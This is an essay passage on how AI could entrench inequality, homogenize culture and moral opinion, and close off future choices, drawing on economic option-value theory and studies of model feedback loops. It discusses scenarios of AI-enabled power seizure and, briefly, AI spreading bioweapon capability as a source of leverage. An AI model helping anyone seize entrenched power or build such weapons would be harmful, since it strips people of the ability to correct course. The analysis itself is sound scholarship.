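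Inequality between countries would be harder to undo. Over the past 75 years, poor countries have on average been catching up, because they could import machines and put underused labor to work with them. If labor no longer mattered, Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end, leaving each country's income roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Even in a democracy, a poor country's voters cannot tax capital that foreigners own elsewhere. The gap could therefore persist without anyone seizing power, because no government has authority over both rich and poor countries.

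### Whether wealth would capture the state first

Within a country, inequality would become nearly irreversible if the rich gained control of the government before it taxed them. They could lower their own taxes, weaken elections and protect their position by force. Inequality would then last as long as their regime, and the chance of it ending in any given year would depend on how hard it was to remove them from power.

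Carvalho describes how this could happen. Governments that fear falling behind their rivals might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to speed up development. The companies could then buy up energy, logistics and other industries, and become partners of the security services because their systems have military uses. The elite would need ordinary people less as workers or soldiers, and would have a reason to dismantle public education and oppose a universal basic income. People might also stop learning skills that AI performs better, which would further weaken their bargaining power.

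He presents this as an unlikely but extreme outcome and supports it with reasoning and historical analogies. The outcome would also require wealthy people with competing interests to cooperate, or one group of them to defeat the others. But democracies can fail to reduce inequality even if nobody seizes power. The United States has become more unequal even though its government never lost the power to tax.

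Whether AI-driven inequality could be undone depends on whether reform, in the form of effective taxation, comes before the wealthy capture the government. If reform and capture have low, constant yearly chances p and q, reform comes first with probability p/(p + q). With a 5% yearly chance of reform and a 1% chance of capture, reform comes first about 83% of the time. If growing fortunes shifted those chances to 2% and 4%, that would fall to about 33%. Nobody has measured either rate for an AI economy, but if wealth buys influence, delay lowers the chance of reform and raises the chance of capture.

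Trammell and Patel think ordinary people might keep political power even if they lose their economic importance. They suggest that the ability to cause destruction can also give people power, and that AI may spread this ability widely, for example by helping people engineer biological weapons. They hope a society could find a safer way to give everyone enough power to demand a say. Basing democracy on such weapons would be alarming, because a population able to threaten its rulers with a virus could also release one by accident. A regime with the surveillance described in the previous section would also make these weapons its first target.

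Their proposal to redistribute capital itself is more promising. If the state taxed a few owners and sent everyone else a monthly payment, the owners would still control the machines and could use them to press for an end to the payments. No small group of owners would exist to capture the state if most people owned a substantial share of the machines. Such a reform would be easiest to win while strikes still hurt employers. As Carvalho recounts, the advanced economies built their welfare states after industrialization to head off socialist revolution, when employers and armies needed workers.

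## Whether a homogenized culture could recover

A government trying to undo inequality could redistribute wealth. It could not restore a culture that way, because much of a culture exists only in what people know, say and do. If AI led most of the world to write, argue and judge alike, recovery would depend on what remained to rebuild from.

Part of a culture is a stock of things earlier generations made, such as books, recordings, grammars and styles of painting. Archives can keep this stock for centuries while nobody uses it. Renaissance scholars found Latin works in monastery libraries that almost nobody had read for hundreds of years, and writers were soon imitating those works.

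The other part is what keeps producing new variety: communities that live somewhat apart, teachers who pass on a craft, and people who refuse to conform. An archive can't preserve these. A society that lost its library would soon write new books if its people still disagreed with each other, but if everyone thought alike, they might write little that was new even with every book ever printed.

### The feedback loop

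AI could make culture less varied through a feedback loop. A language model trained to predict text that people wrote learns common phrasings and opinions better than rare ones. Developers then adjust the model using ratings from many people, which favors answers that most raters like. Users ask the model for help with essays and keep much of what it writes. Some of those essays end up online, where developers collect text to train the next model, so that model's training text contains even more of the common phrasings.

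How far a minority view declines depends on whether people who write without AI keep their own habits. Suppose that 20% of texts express the view, that each new model expresses it half as often as its training text does, and that the model writes half of all new text. If the unaided writers keep their habits, the view's share falls with each new model but settles at about 13%. If they instead come to express the view only as often as the text they read does, its share shrinks by a quarter with each model and falls to about 1% after ten.

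People who never use language models will probably still drift somewhat toward sounding like those who do. Zhivar Sourati, who studies how the models affect writing, says in an article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college that non-users would feel pressure to sound like the users around them.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of this loop. It uses "lock-in" to mean that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent, which is narrower than the settling of the long-run future. Its hypothesis is that the loop will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs, which will then be hard to change with opposing evidence.

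In one formal model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. In every period, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and averages it with their earlier ones. Each also tells an AI system their current estimate and how much evidence they think supports it. The AI combines these reports and announces the result, which people use to update their beliefs. They mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already includes what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice and become too confident. They report this inflated confidence back to the AI, and the next round inflates it further.

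Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's evidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain never to settle on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

and certain to reach it otherwise. To see why, take 100 people and set both weights at 0.2. Everyone reports a belief that rests on one measurement. The AI counts each report as a fifth of a measurement, which adds up to 20, and each person counts the AI's answer at a fifth of that, or 4. One measurement has come back as four. After ten trips around the loop, its echo weighs as much as a million measurements, while real ones still arrive one at a time. Whatever errors the first few measurements contained will therefore dominate. With both weights at 0.1, the echo returns at exactly its original strength, and below that it fades.

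A large population does not guarantee that the condition is met because, as Qiu and colleagues caution, people tend to give less weight to each voice as a group grows. If the AI gave everyone's reports combined the weight of one person's, and people gave the AI half weight, the left-hand side would be 0.5 regardless of the population's size.

Their proof also allows for recovery. The people in the model never stop taking measurements, and their private averages keep getting more accurate even while their stated beliefs go wrong. Anyone who stopped trusting the AI would therefore return at once to a nearly correct estimate. If people stopped measuring for themselves because the AI seemed to know already, they would have no such estimate to return to.

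Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played a supposed expert authority that only summarized what the 100 believed. On all four questions, opinions started out spread across the range but had gathered near one extreme after 200 rounds. But the simulated people never received new evidence, so the simulations could not show whether it would have changed their minds. Since one model played everybody, some of the agreement may come from its own leanings.

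The third part of the study uses WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had over a year on a website offering access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in these conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

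The diversity of these concepts fell over time in users' messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested whether the trend bent downward when the site switched to a newer version of a model, reasoning that most other influences change gradually and would not cause a sudden bend on that date. On their main measure, it bent downward at all three switches they could study. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

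Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not yet certain why the drops happened. People might have asked a narrower set of questions because a new version was better at some tasks. What people ask a chatbot about is also a poor guide to what they believe. The data include no case where the loop stopped, so they cannot show whether diversity would have returned.

### Whether variety returns when people stop

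An experiment by Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, makes it easier to see what recovery would require. They collected short stories and scientific hypotheses, some from people working alone and some that people or AI produced with one AI model, and calculated how varied the whole set would be if a share x of the population used the AI:

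diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × D.

Here H is the average difference between two unaided answers, A is the average difference between two AI-assisted answers, and D is the average difference between an unaided answer and an assisted one. Diversity generally fell as x rose, and fell most when people copied the AI's answer. If x goes back to zero, diversity returns to H. But this is true by construction, because the unaided answers came from people who had worked without the AI. In the real world, people who gave up AI might no longer give such varied answers.

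In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a pen, every day for a week. About half used ChatGPT on the five middle days, and nobody used it on the first or last day. A month later, everyone did one more task unaided. The ChatGPT group's advantage in creativity had largely disappeared by the seventh day, but their ideas still resembled one another more than the other group's did. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, average similarity was about 0.35 in both groups at the start. A month later, it was 0.39 among former users and 0.33 among the rest.

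That is a small difference in a small sample, and the students presumably kept using ChatGPT for other things during the month. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies and found a small homogenizing effect overall. In the few studies that also gave people a later task, the effect seemed to carry over, but de Rooij and Biskjaer consider this finding preliminary. Nobody has followed people for years, or studied children who learned to write with AI and then had to write without it.

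Changing the AI might help more quickly than giving it up. Nguyen and colleagues found that story diversity held up when the agent drew on a mixture of models and personas instead of one. The models' output would have to differ, though. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 22 chatbots gave answers much more alike than those of 102 people.

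### What the loss of languages shows

People speak about 7,000 languages today, and linguists consider around 40% of them endangered, which usually means that fewer and fewer children are learning them. Many have no dictionary and few recordings. If the last speaker of such a language dies, the language is permanently lost because too little of it was recorded to revive it.

Good records are not enough to revive a language either. A child learns a language from people who speak it all day, so somebody has to raise children in a language they learned as adults, while their neighbors and employers use another. Each family that tries makes it a little easier for the next, but nearly all the difficulty falls on the first families. Ireland's government has supported Irish for a century, including through lessons for almost every schoolchild. In the 2022 census, only about 72,000 people said they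 spoke it daily outside the education system.

Hebrew is usually considered the only language to have lost all its native speakers and later become the everyday speech of a whole society. People had stopped using it in daily conversation by about AD 200, but Jews went on praying, studying and writing letters in it, so many thousands of people could still read it well in the nineteenth century. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who settled in Jerusalem in 1881, raised his son to speak only Hebrew, and teachers in the new Jewish settlements taught their classes in it. The settlers also needed a common language because they had arrived speaking Yiddish, Arabic, Russian and Ladino, whereas the Irish already shared English. The revived Hebrew was still new in many ways, with thousands of invented words and an accent shaped by the languages its revivers grew up with.

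Hebrew had a large stock of texts, a community that cared about it, and a practical reason to switch to it. Few endangered languages have all three. AI could add to the texts by transcribing recordings, and could perhaps help the community by giving learners conversation practice. It would probably weaken the practical reason to switch, since good automatic translation lets people get by in the language they already speak. But parents often give up a small language for access to jobs and books, and translation might let them keep it without losing that access.

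### Print, schools and broadcasting

Earlier technologies also made cultures more alike. Printers sold more books by using the dialects with the most readers, and those dialects became national standards. Radio and television carried the speech of a few cities into homes nationwide. Yet new subcultures still formed in the eras of print and broadcasting. Cheap pamphlets helped religious dissenters as much as they helped governments. In the 1970s, young people in the Bronx created hip-hop by playing commercial records on ordinary turntables. Linguists have also found that the speech of some American cities grew further apart while national television spread.

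National schooling did more lasting damage to small languages than radio did. French schools taught only in French for generations and often punished children for speaking Breton. Breton had about a million speakers around 1950, but by then many parents had decided to raise their children in French, and between 100,000 and 200,000 speakers remain. A farmer who listened to Paris radio could still speak Breton with his neighbors, whereas the schools reached children before they could pass the language on.

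By this comparison, an AI model that adults use to polish their emails is more like radio. An AI tutor that teaches most of the world's children to read, argue and tell right from wrong would be more like the French schools. But the tutor could also teach in Breton at little cost, so its effect would depend a lot on who chooses what it teaches.

| What disappears | What people could rebuild it from | How hard the loss would be to undo |
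|---|---|---|
| Variety in prose style | Older books and anyone who wants to write differently | Easy for one writer, slower for a society |
| A well-recorded language | Recordings, grammars and families willing to use it | Very hard, and the result would differ from the original |
| An unrecorded language | Nothing | Impossible |
| Communities that live apart | New groups, if people have the freedom and time to form them | Likely to take generations |
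| Disagreement about right and wrong | Old arguments, if anyone takes them seriously | Possible, but perhaps nobody would try |

### Why uniform moral opinion is worse than uniform style

So far, AI's measurable effects seem to be mostly in the easiest row. Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds something similar in 61,565 programs submitted to data-science competitions. After ChatGPT's release, programmers quickly converged on 42 as the arbitrary number that starts their random-number generators, but their problem-solving strategies did not necessarily become narrower.

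People who tire of uniform prose can start writing differently, because the uniformity has left their taste intact. Uniform moral opinion is harder to recover from because it also shapes the judgments people would use to notice that something was wrong. Slavery is the clearest historical case. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, condemned owning slaves, and his sermon survived in Christian libraries, but no organized movement for abolition appeared until the eighteenth century. Nine of the twelve men who founded the main British campaign against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers, members of a small church that had long lived by its own rules. Parliament banned the trade twenty years later. The argument had been available for some 1,400 years to anyone who could read it, but no group separate enough from the wider culture had taken it up.

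A society that agreed on a mistaken morality could remain free to change and still never choose to. Its chance of abandoning that morality in any given year could then be as low as a dictatorship's chance of ending, even without police. Nobody would have to intend this result, as a ruler would if he designed his subjects to approve of him. USC Dornsife reports studies in which people's opinions moved toward those of a biased AI model they had used, so ordinary use of AI could have some of the same effect.

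Moral agreement isn't always a loss. Almost everyone now condemns slavery, and few people would want to restore the disagreement. But people can be just as sure of their morality when they are wrong, so a society would need some dissenters to discover its mistakes. People who suffer under an arrangement often come to doubt it, whatever they were taught, which is a reason to think that beliefs alone would rarely be as durable as an automated police force. A false belief about people who cannot object, such as those not yet born, would meet much less of this doubt.

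### Moral diversity among those who hold power

Variety of opinion also matters among the people who control the future, even if everyone else has lost influence. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* concludes that between 10,000 and 1 million people should share power if the aim is a future close to the best possible one, assuming that they differ as much as randomly chosen people do.

One of its models has three main types of people. A few, whom it calls bodhisattvas after the Buddhist term, are strongly committed to the values that are in fact correct. A few rivals want the same distant resources for something incompatible. Most people are easygoing and care little what happens in remote galaxies. The bodhisattvas can then obtain a large share of those galaxies cheaply, provided that at least one of them is among the powerful. If p is the rate of bodhisattvas, q the rate of rivals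 and N the number who hold power, the expected share of the possible value is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

In one of Forethought's examples, both rates are 1 in 10,000. A group of 25 rulers would then achieve about 0.25% of the possible value, a group of 10,000 would achieve 43%, and larger groups would approach 50%.

More people in power could also make it easier to fund things that everyone values a little. Someone who values a shared project at one-thousandth of a private one will contribute only if at least a thousand people do the same. Rulers whose equals disagree with them may also think harder about their own values. Forethought expects most of this second benefit to come from moving from one ruler to between ten and a hundred, since a lone dictator may hear only flattery.

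Diversity also makes conflict and failures of coordination more likely, and it raises the chance that someone in power would cause mass destruction or threaten it to extort concessions. If one person in a million would cause such destruction and could succeed alone, the expected share for 10,000 rulers would barely change, but for a million rulers it would fall from 50% to about 18%. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one person could do so much damage. When the model includes such people, adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000 and does harm beyond that.

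These numbers rest on guesses, as the author acknowledges. The essay's estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. It also assumes that some moral view is correct and that the value of the future is proportional to the resources devoted to it. The analysis leaves out two reasons to share power more widely: concentrated power is unfair, and people who seize it are probably worse than average. The author's best guess is therefore that the ideal number is higher than the models' estimates.

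A homogenized culture would break the assumption that powerholders differ as much as random people do. Suppose that a million people shared power but that AI had sorted them into a hundred groups, each with a single moral outlook. The formula would then apply to a hundred powerholders rather than a million, and the expected share would fall from 50% to about 1%. Spreading ownership of the machines would prevent a small group from ruling everyone else, but a million owners who had all learned their morals from the same few models might use the machines much as a small group would.

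## Option value and the case for not closing off choices

A society that still contains people with different moral views can find out that it was wrong and change course. A permanent regime or a uniform culture takes that ability away. Economists studying forests and wild land worked out how to value keeping choices open, and philosophers use similar reasoning to explain why preventing human extinction matters.

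### Waiting for better information

Suppose a government must decide whether to dam a wild valley, and nobody knows how much later generations will care about the valley. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes choices of this kind, in which development is permanent but preservation leaves development possible later. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a highway around Paris that threatened public forests. Both papers show that when one choice cannot be undone and information will improve, the reversible choice has extra value that ordinary calculations leave out.

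A two-period example shows where the extra value comes from. Committing to a project pays 10 now. In the next period the project turns out to be worth either +40 or −50, with equal chances, and the government cannot withdraw. Committing now is therefore worth

10 + 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 50 = 5.

If the government waits, it earns nothing now, but it learns which outcome is coming and commits only if the news is good. Waiting is worth

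0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20.

An analyst who ignores later learning replaces the uncertain outcome with its average, −5. He concludes that the government would never want to commit in the next period, so he values waiting at 0. Because 5 is more than 0, he mistakenly recommends committing now. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain benefits with averages in this way.

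The general result needs only one step more. Let D be the next period's benefit if the government has developed the land, and P the benefit if it has preserved it. A government that has waited and learned can expect E[max(D, P)], the average of the better outcome in each case. A government that has waited without learning can expect only max(E[D], E[P]), the better of the two averages. The difference,

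E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

is the option value. It is never negative, because a government that hears the news can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. In the example it is 20 − 0 = 20. The result doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the government in the example cares only about averages.

Fisher also shows that this equals the value that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck attach to a firm's option to postpone an investment. They liken the chance to invest to a financial call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker will learn something and still be free to act on it. Survival and political freedom both affect whether the decision-maker will have that freedom.

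Waiting can be better than committing even if the news is sometimes wrong. If the news is right with probability a, and the government follows it, waiting is worth 45a − 25. If it is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 11, which is still more than committing is worth. If it is right two times in three, the two choices are equally good.

### When waiting is the wrong choice

The example involves an all-or-nothing choice, but many choices are matters of degree, such as how much coal to burn. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that the irreversibility effect does not always hold and gave a sufficient condition for it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognize, but fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning that they strongly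 prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. Roughly, people who expect to make better decisions later also expect to be better off later, so to keep their consumption steady they may consume more today, even if this uses up something they can't replace.

Keeping an option open is also worthless if nobody would ever use it. In the 1990s, the economists Charles Kolstad, Alistair Ulph and David Ulph applied the theory to climate change. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, but this irreversibility is only a reason for extra caution if people who received bad news would want to take carbon dioxide back out of the air. If they would only want to emit less from then on, earlier emissions have not closed off anything they would have chosen.

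Precaution can be irreversible too, as Kolstad and Pindyck pointed out about expensive pollution controls. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, makes the same point about equipment that has only one use, such as fishing boats. If waiting in the example costs the government 18 that it can never recover, waiting is worth only 2, and committing is better. Waiting is better only if it costs less than 15.

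Delaying AI could cause losses that are just as permanent. If a year's delay postponed a cancer treatment by a year, patients whom the treatment would have saved that year would die. People who argue for delay on the grounds of irreversibility therefore have to compare two irreversible losses, and the theory gives no reason to assume that the loss from going ahead is larger.

Waiting also fails if someone else commits in the meantime. A country that declines to automate its army keeps its own choice open, but its neighbor may automate first and then dictate terms to it. The table applies these complications to the example.

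| Situation | Committing now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Time brings perfect news | 5 | 20 |
| The news is right 80% of the time | 5 | 11 |
| Waiting has an unrecoverable cost of 18 | 5 | 2 |
| A rival has an 80% chance of committing first, which leaves the government with nothing | 5 | 4 |
| Only committing reveals anything | 5 | 0 |

### Adopting a technology that may be hard to abandon

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The paper suggests, for example, that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear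 that the models harmed learning.

They also assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, since a system that writes better prose can also write better disinformation. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will come, but every year without one makes it less likely that one ever will. A planner acting for the whole society should then let a sector switch only if

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck,

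where μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the product starts at 0.5% a year. That looks small, but it multiplies a loss that goes on for good. The damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces.

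In this example, both technologies start out equally good, and the old one improves by 2% a year. The best policy takes about 40 years to spread the new one to every sector if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The formula implies that the first sectors should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one, so adoption of the faster-improving technology should start earlier but finish later.

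Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. The damage also grows faster, so a sector that is stuck with the technology loses more. And more of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

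Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since a social media company could profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each sector according to the harm it might do there, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until it looks safer.

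The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman say nobody knows the true values of the inputs. For entrenched power, their assumption that each sector's chance of being stuck is independent of the others' matters more. With ten sectors and a 50% chance each, all ten would be stuck only about once in a thousand disasters. But if the army and police were among the first to automate, whoever controlled them could stop the schools, courts and newspapers from switching back. The chance of every sector being stuck would then be close to the chance of those two being stuck.

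### Learning by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that time brings information whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Gans (2024) calls this lab learning and disputes the assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. The economist Hanemann (1985) had already pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's result rests on the same assumption. But some harms may appear only when people use a technology in ordinary life, and a government that waited would then learn nothing about them, as in the last row of the table.

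In that situation, the government might do best to try the project on a small scale. Suppose it commits to one-tenth of the project, and this reveals how the whole would turn out. The trial yields 1 now. If the result is good, the government completes the project and gets 40. If it is bad, the government loses 5 on the part it can't abandon. The trial is worth 1 + 20 − 2.5 = 18.5, nearly as much as waiting for free information.

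Gans is less optimistic about small trials. In his model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so a trial in a tenth of the economy would detect a real harm only one time in ten. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that there is a 35% chance the technology is harmful and also does damage of 4, and that the next period counts for 90% as much as this one. Adopting everywhere loses 0.4 on average in the first period. If people can abandon the technology once they see the harm, they keep it only when it is safe, and the next period adds about 0.59 on average. Adopting everywhere at once is then worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

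If nobody can abandon the technology, adopting it everywhere loses about 0.76 in total, and the best choice is not to adopt it at all. But if the chance of harm is 25%, the best choice is to adopt it in half the economy, even though adoption is irreversible. Gans's argument therefore weakens the case for waiting, but irreversibility still matters. Taking a limited irreversible risk now is sometimes the best way to preserve good choices later.

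Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. An AI company decides how far to scale up its technology, can't reverse that scaling, and learns both from it and from the passage of time. The company is more willing to gamble than society is, either because it captures an outsized share of the gains or because others bear much of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who doesn't know what the company knows can get the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A company that scales more slowly than the cap allows usually does so to keep the option of stopping, and society benefits from that caution too.

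Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. But the outcome doesn't show whether a pause would have been a good decision in 2023. In the two-period example, waiting is right even though half the time the news is good and the government has given up 10 for nothing. A fair judgment of the pause would depend on what people could reasonably have expected to learn from it and what they expected to give up.

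Waiting can also stop being useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during a period of very rapid AI progress. A one-month pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by 0.117, which raises the chance of avoiding disaster by a factor of about 1.12. If developers use their research computing for safety work during the pause, the reduction rises to 0.255. But a pause after about month 16 does more harm than good. By then the existing system is already dangerous, so each month of pausing adds risk, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. The exact month depends on the scenario, and later pauses could be worth more if stronger AI made safety research more productive.

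### Survival as a way of keeping options open

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom applies the idea to humanity as a whole. He thinks our current views about what is valuable may be badly confused, so we should preserve, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to recognize value and steer toward it. Extinction would end that ability. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that once humanity is safe from existential risks, it should take time for a "long reflection" on which future would be best before doing anything it can't undo.

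This argument has the same structure as Arrow and Fisher's, with extinction as the irreversible development and later wisdom as the new information. Even someone who fears that the future will contain more suffering than happiness has a reason to want humanity to survive, since later generations will know more and could prevent the worst outcomes.

The strength of the argument depends on how likely they are to do so. Suppose that the long-term future will be worth +40 or −50 compared with extinction, again with equal chances, and that people would avert the bad outcome with probability s, getting 0 instead. The expected value of survival is then

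0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × (1 − s) × 50 = 25s − 5.

If later people always avert the bad outcome, survival is worth 20, the same as waiting for perfect news. If they never do, it is worth −5. Survival has a positive value only if s is above 20%. The calculation covers only the distant future, not the lives that extinction would cut short or the wrong of killing people, so a low s is no reason to welcome extinction.

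The main objection to the option value argument is that survival preserves options only for whoever holds power, which does good only if they would use those options well. Talking about "humanity" obscures this because it makes the species sound like one person who survives, learns and then decides. The people who learn that something is wrong may not be the people who can change it. Peasants under a cruel king usually knew what was wrong long before anyone with power did anything about it.

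The objection is stronger than it first looks because s is the chance of correction in the bad cases only. A future is especially likely to go badly when those in charge are cruel, indifferent or unwilling to listen, and such people are the least likely to correct it. Suppose rulers in the good half of cases would always correct a serious mistake, but rulers in the bad half would do so only 10% of the time. Then s is 10%, which makes survival worth −2.5. Using the 55% average across all cases would wrongly make it worth nearly 9.

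Reflection might also lead people to the wrong answer. Long reflection helps only if some people disagree with the prevailing view and others take them seriously. A homogenized culture could reflect for a thousand years and only become more certain of what it already believed. In the two-period example, waiting was justified only if the news was right at least two times in three, and nobody knows whether humanity's moral progress would be that reliable.

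Defenders of the argument can accept much of this. They can still reply that we are poorly placed to estimate s, that later people would at least have our evidence as well as their own, and that a low s is a reason to seek better decision-makers. But by replying this way, they concede that survival alone is not enough, and that the reasons to protect humanity's options are also reasons to protect the conditions under which people could use them.

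### How entrenched power destroys option value

By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, an action destroys option value if it stops people from acting on what they later learn, whether or not anyone dies. Extinction does this by leaving nobody to learn or act. Under an entrenched regime, billions of people may go on learning, but only the rulers can change course, and they may not want to. Bostrom's and Ord's reason for preventing extinction is therefore also a reason for preventing entrenched power.

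A regime can reduce option value even if its ruler can still change any policy he likes, because those options are worth only as much as his chance of using them well. He may have surrounded himself with people or AI systems that never contradict him, and he has little reason to look for mistakes that benefit him. In a free society, a reformer who fails to persuade one government can try the next one, or another country.

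This step assumes that people who share power would correct serious mistakes more often than an entrenched ruler would. Someone who thinks most voters are short-sighted and selfish might doubt this and prefer a wise dictator. But nobody has a reliable way to choose one, or to remove him if the choice turns out badly. A democracy that makes a bad choice can usually choose again, and option value measures that advantage.

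How much option value a regime destroys depends on its exit rate, since people regain the choice only if the regime ends before civilization does. If civilization lasts 10,000 years on average, people would outlive a regime averaging 200 years about 98% of the time, but one averaging 100,000 years only about 9% of the time. A regime that falls after a few centuries therefore leaves most of humanity's long-term options intact, unless it makes other irreversible choices while it lasts.

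Expansion into space could permanently close off humanity's choices. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill writes that the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company with a temporary lead could seize enough of it to outgrow all its rivals for good, perhaps without using force. Choices could also be lost without a dictator, as in an example from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, where many independent groups send settlers in different directions and can never again act together. MacAskill therefore wants governments to delay large-scale settlement and resource extraction until they have agreed on rules.

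### Commitments that expire

MacAskill also recommends preventing autocracy, slowing AI's rapid self-improvement, and making new institutions explicitly temporary. He warns that nobody has examined these ideas in depth and that some may do harm. Slowing down is difficult because the United States and China would each fear that the other would secretly race ahead. But he thinks that leaders on both sides would dislike an upheaval that might cost them their positions, and that each country could monitor the other, which makes repeated cooperation possible.

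Making institutions temporary is the most direct use of option value. A new law or treaty would expire after, say, 20 years unless people voted to renew it. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He chose 19 years because, by the mortality tables of his time, about half of the adults then living would have died by then. AI could undermine this reasoning if rulers stopped aging, or if it caused centuries of change in a decade. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after computers had performed a certain amount of computation.

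Governments used this method to set up Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites. The founding countries began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which took effect four years after that. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks the method suits questions nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have.

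A law with an expiry date ends unless legislators vote to renew it, so ending it doesn't require officials to repeal what they created, which they are reluctant to do. But this safeguard works only if the people it restrains don't control the vote. The Enabling Act of 1933, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then the Nazis had banned every other party, and their parliament renewed the act in 1937 and again in 1939.

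### Lock-ins that protect later choice

Since 1949, Article 79 of Germany's constitution has forbidden any amendment that abandons human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. This is a deliberate attempt to preserve choice through lock-in. Voters can keep changing almost everything else because they can't lawfully abolish the system that lets them do so.

The option-value theorem, which implies that an extra option never hurts, applies to one decision-maker with stable aims. In a society, the people who hold power change, and one of them may use an option to take away everyone else's, so closing off that option can make people more likely to keep the rest. Suppose that each generation has a 2% chance of producing a leader who would abolish elections if he could. If nothing stops such leaders, the chance that elections survive fifty generations is about 36%. If a protected constitution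 cuts the risk of abolition to 0.2% per generation, the chance rises to about 90%.

Finnveden and colleagues say that some kinds of stability may be crucial to the long-run survival of liberal democracy. They think AI-based institutions could pursue certain goals for millions of years, such as keeping civilization's decisions democratic and enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction. They also think values might become stable without anyone intending it, if inventions stopped, people no longer died of old age, and AI systems served any goal equally well. In that case, refusing to lock anything in would keep the future open only for a while, and the outcome would then depend on who held power when values stabilized.

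Beneficial lock-in also has problems, because people often disagree about which rules protect choice, and a group can present its own preferences as basic rights. The United States Constitution originally barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. For the people the traders enslaved, this protected a right to take away their freedom. The protection expired in 1808, and Congress's ban on the trade took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed.

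Locking in how people decide would probably be safer than locking in what they decide. Free elections, free speech and the right to leave a country all help people notice mistakes and act on them, whereas a permanent official religion or economic system does not. But the two can't be fully separated, because someone has to decide who gets a vote. If AI systems turned out to be conscious, permanently limiting the vote to humans could be a grave injustice, but permanently giving AI systems the vote could hand control to whoever makes the most copies.

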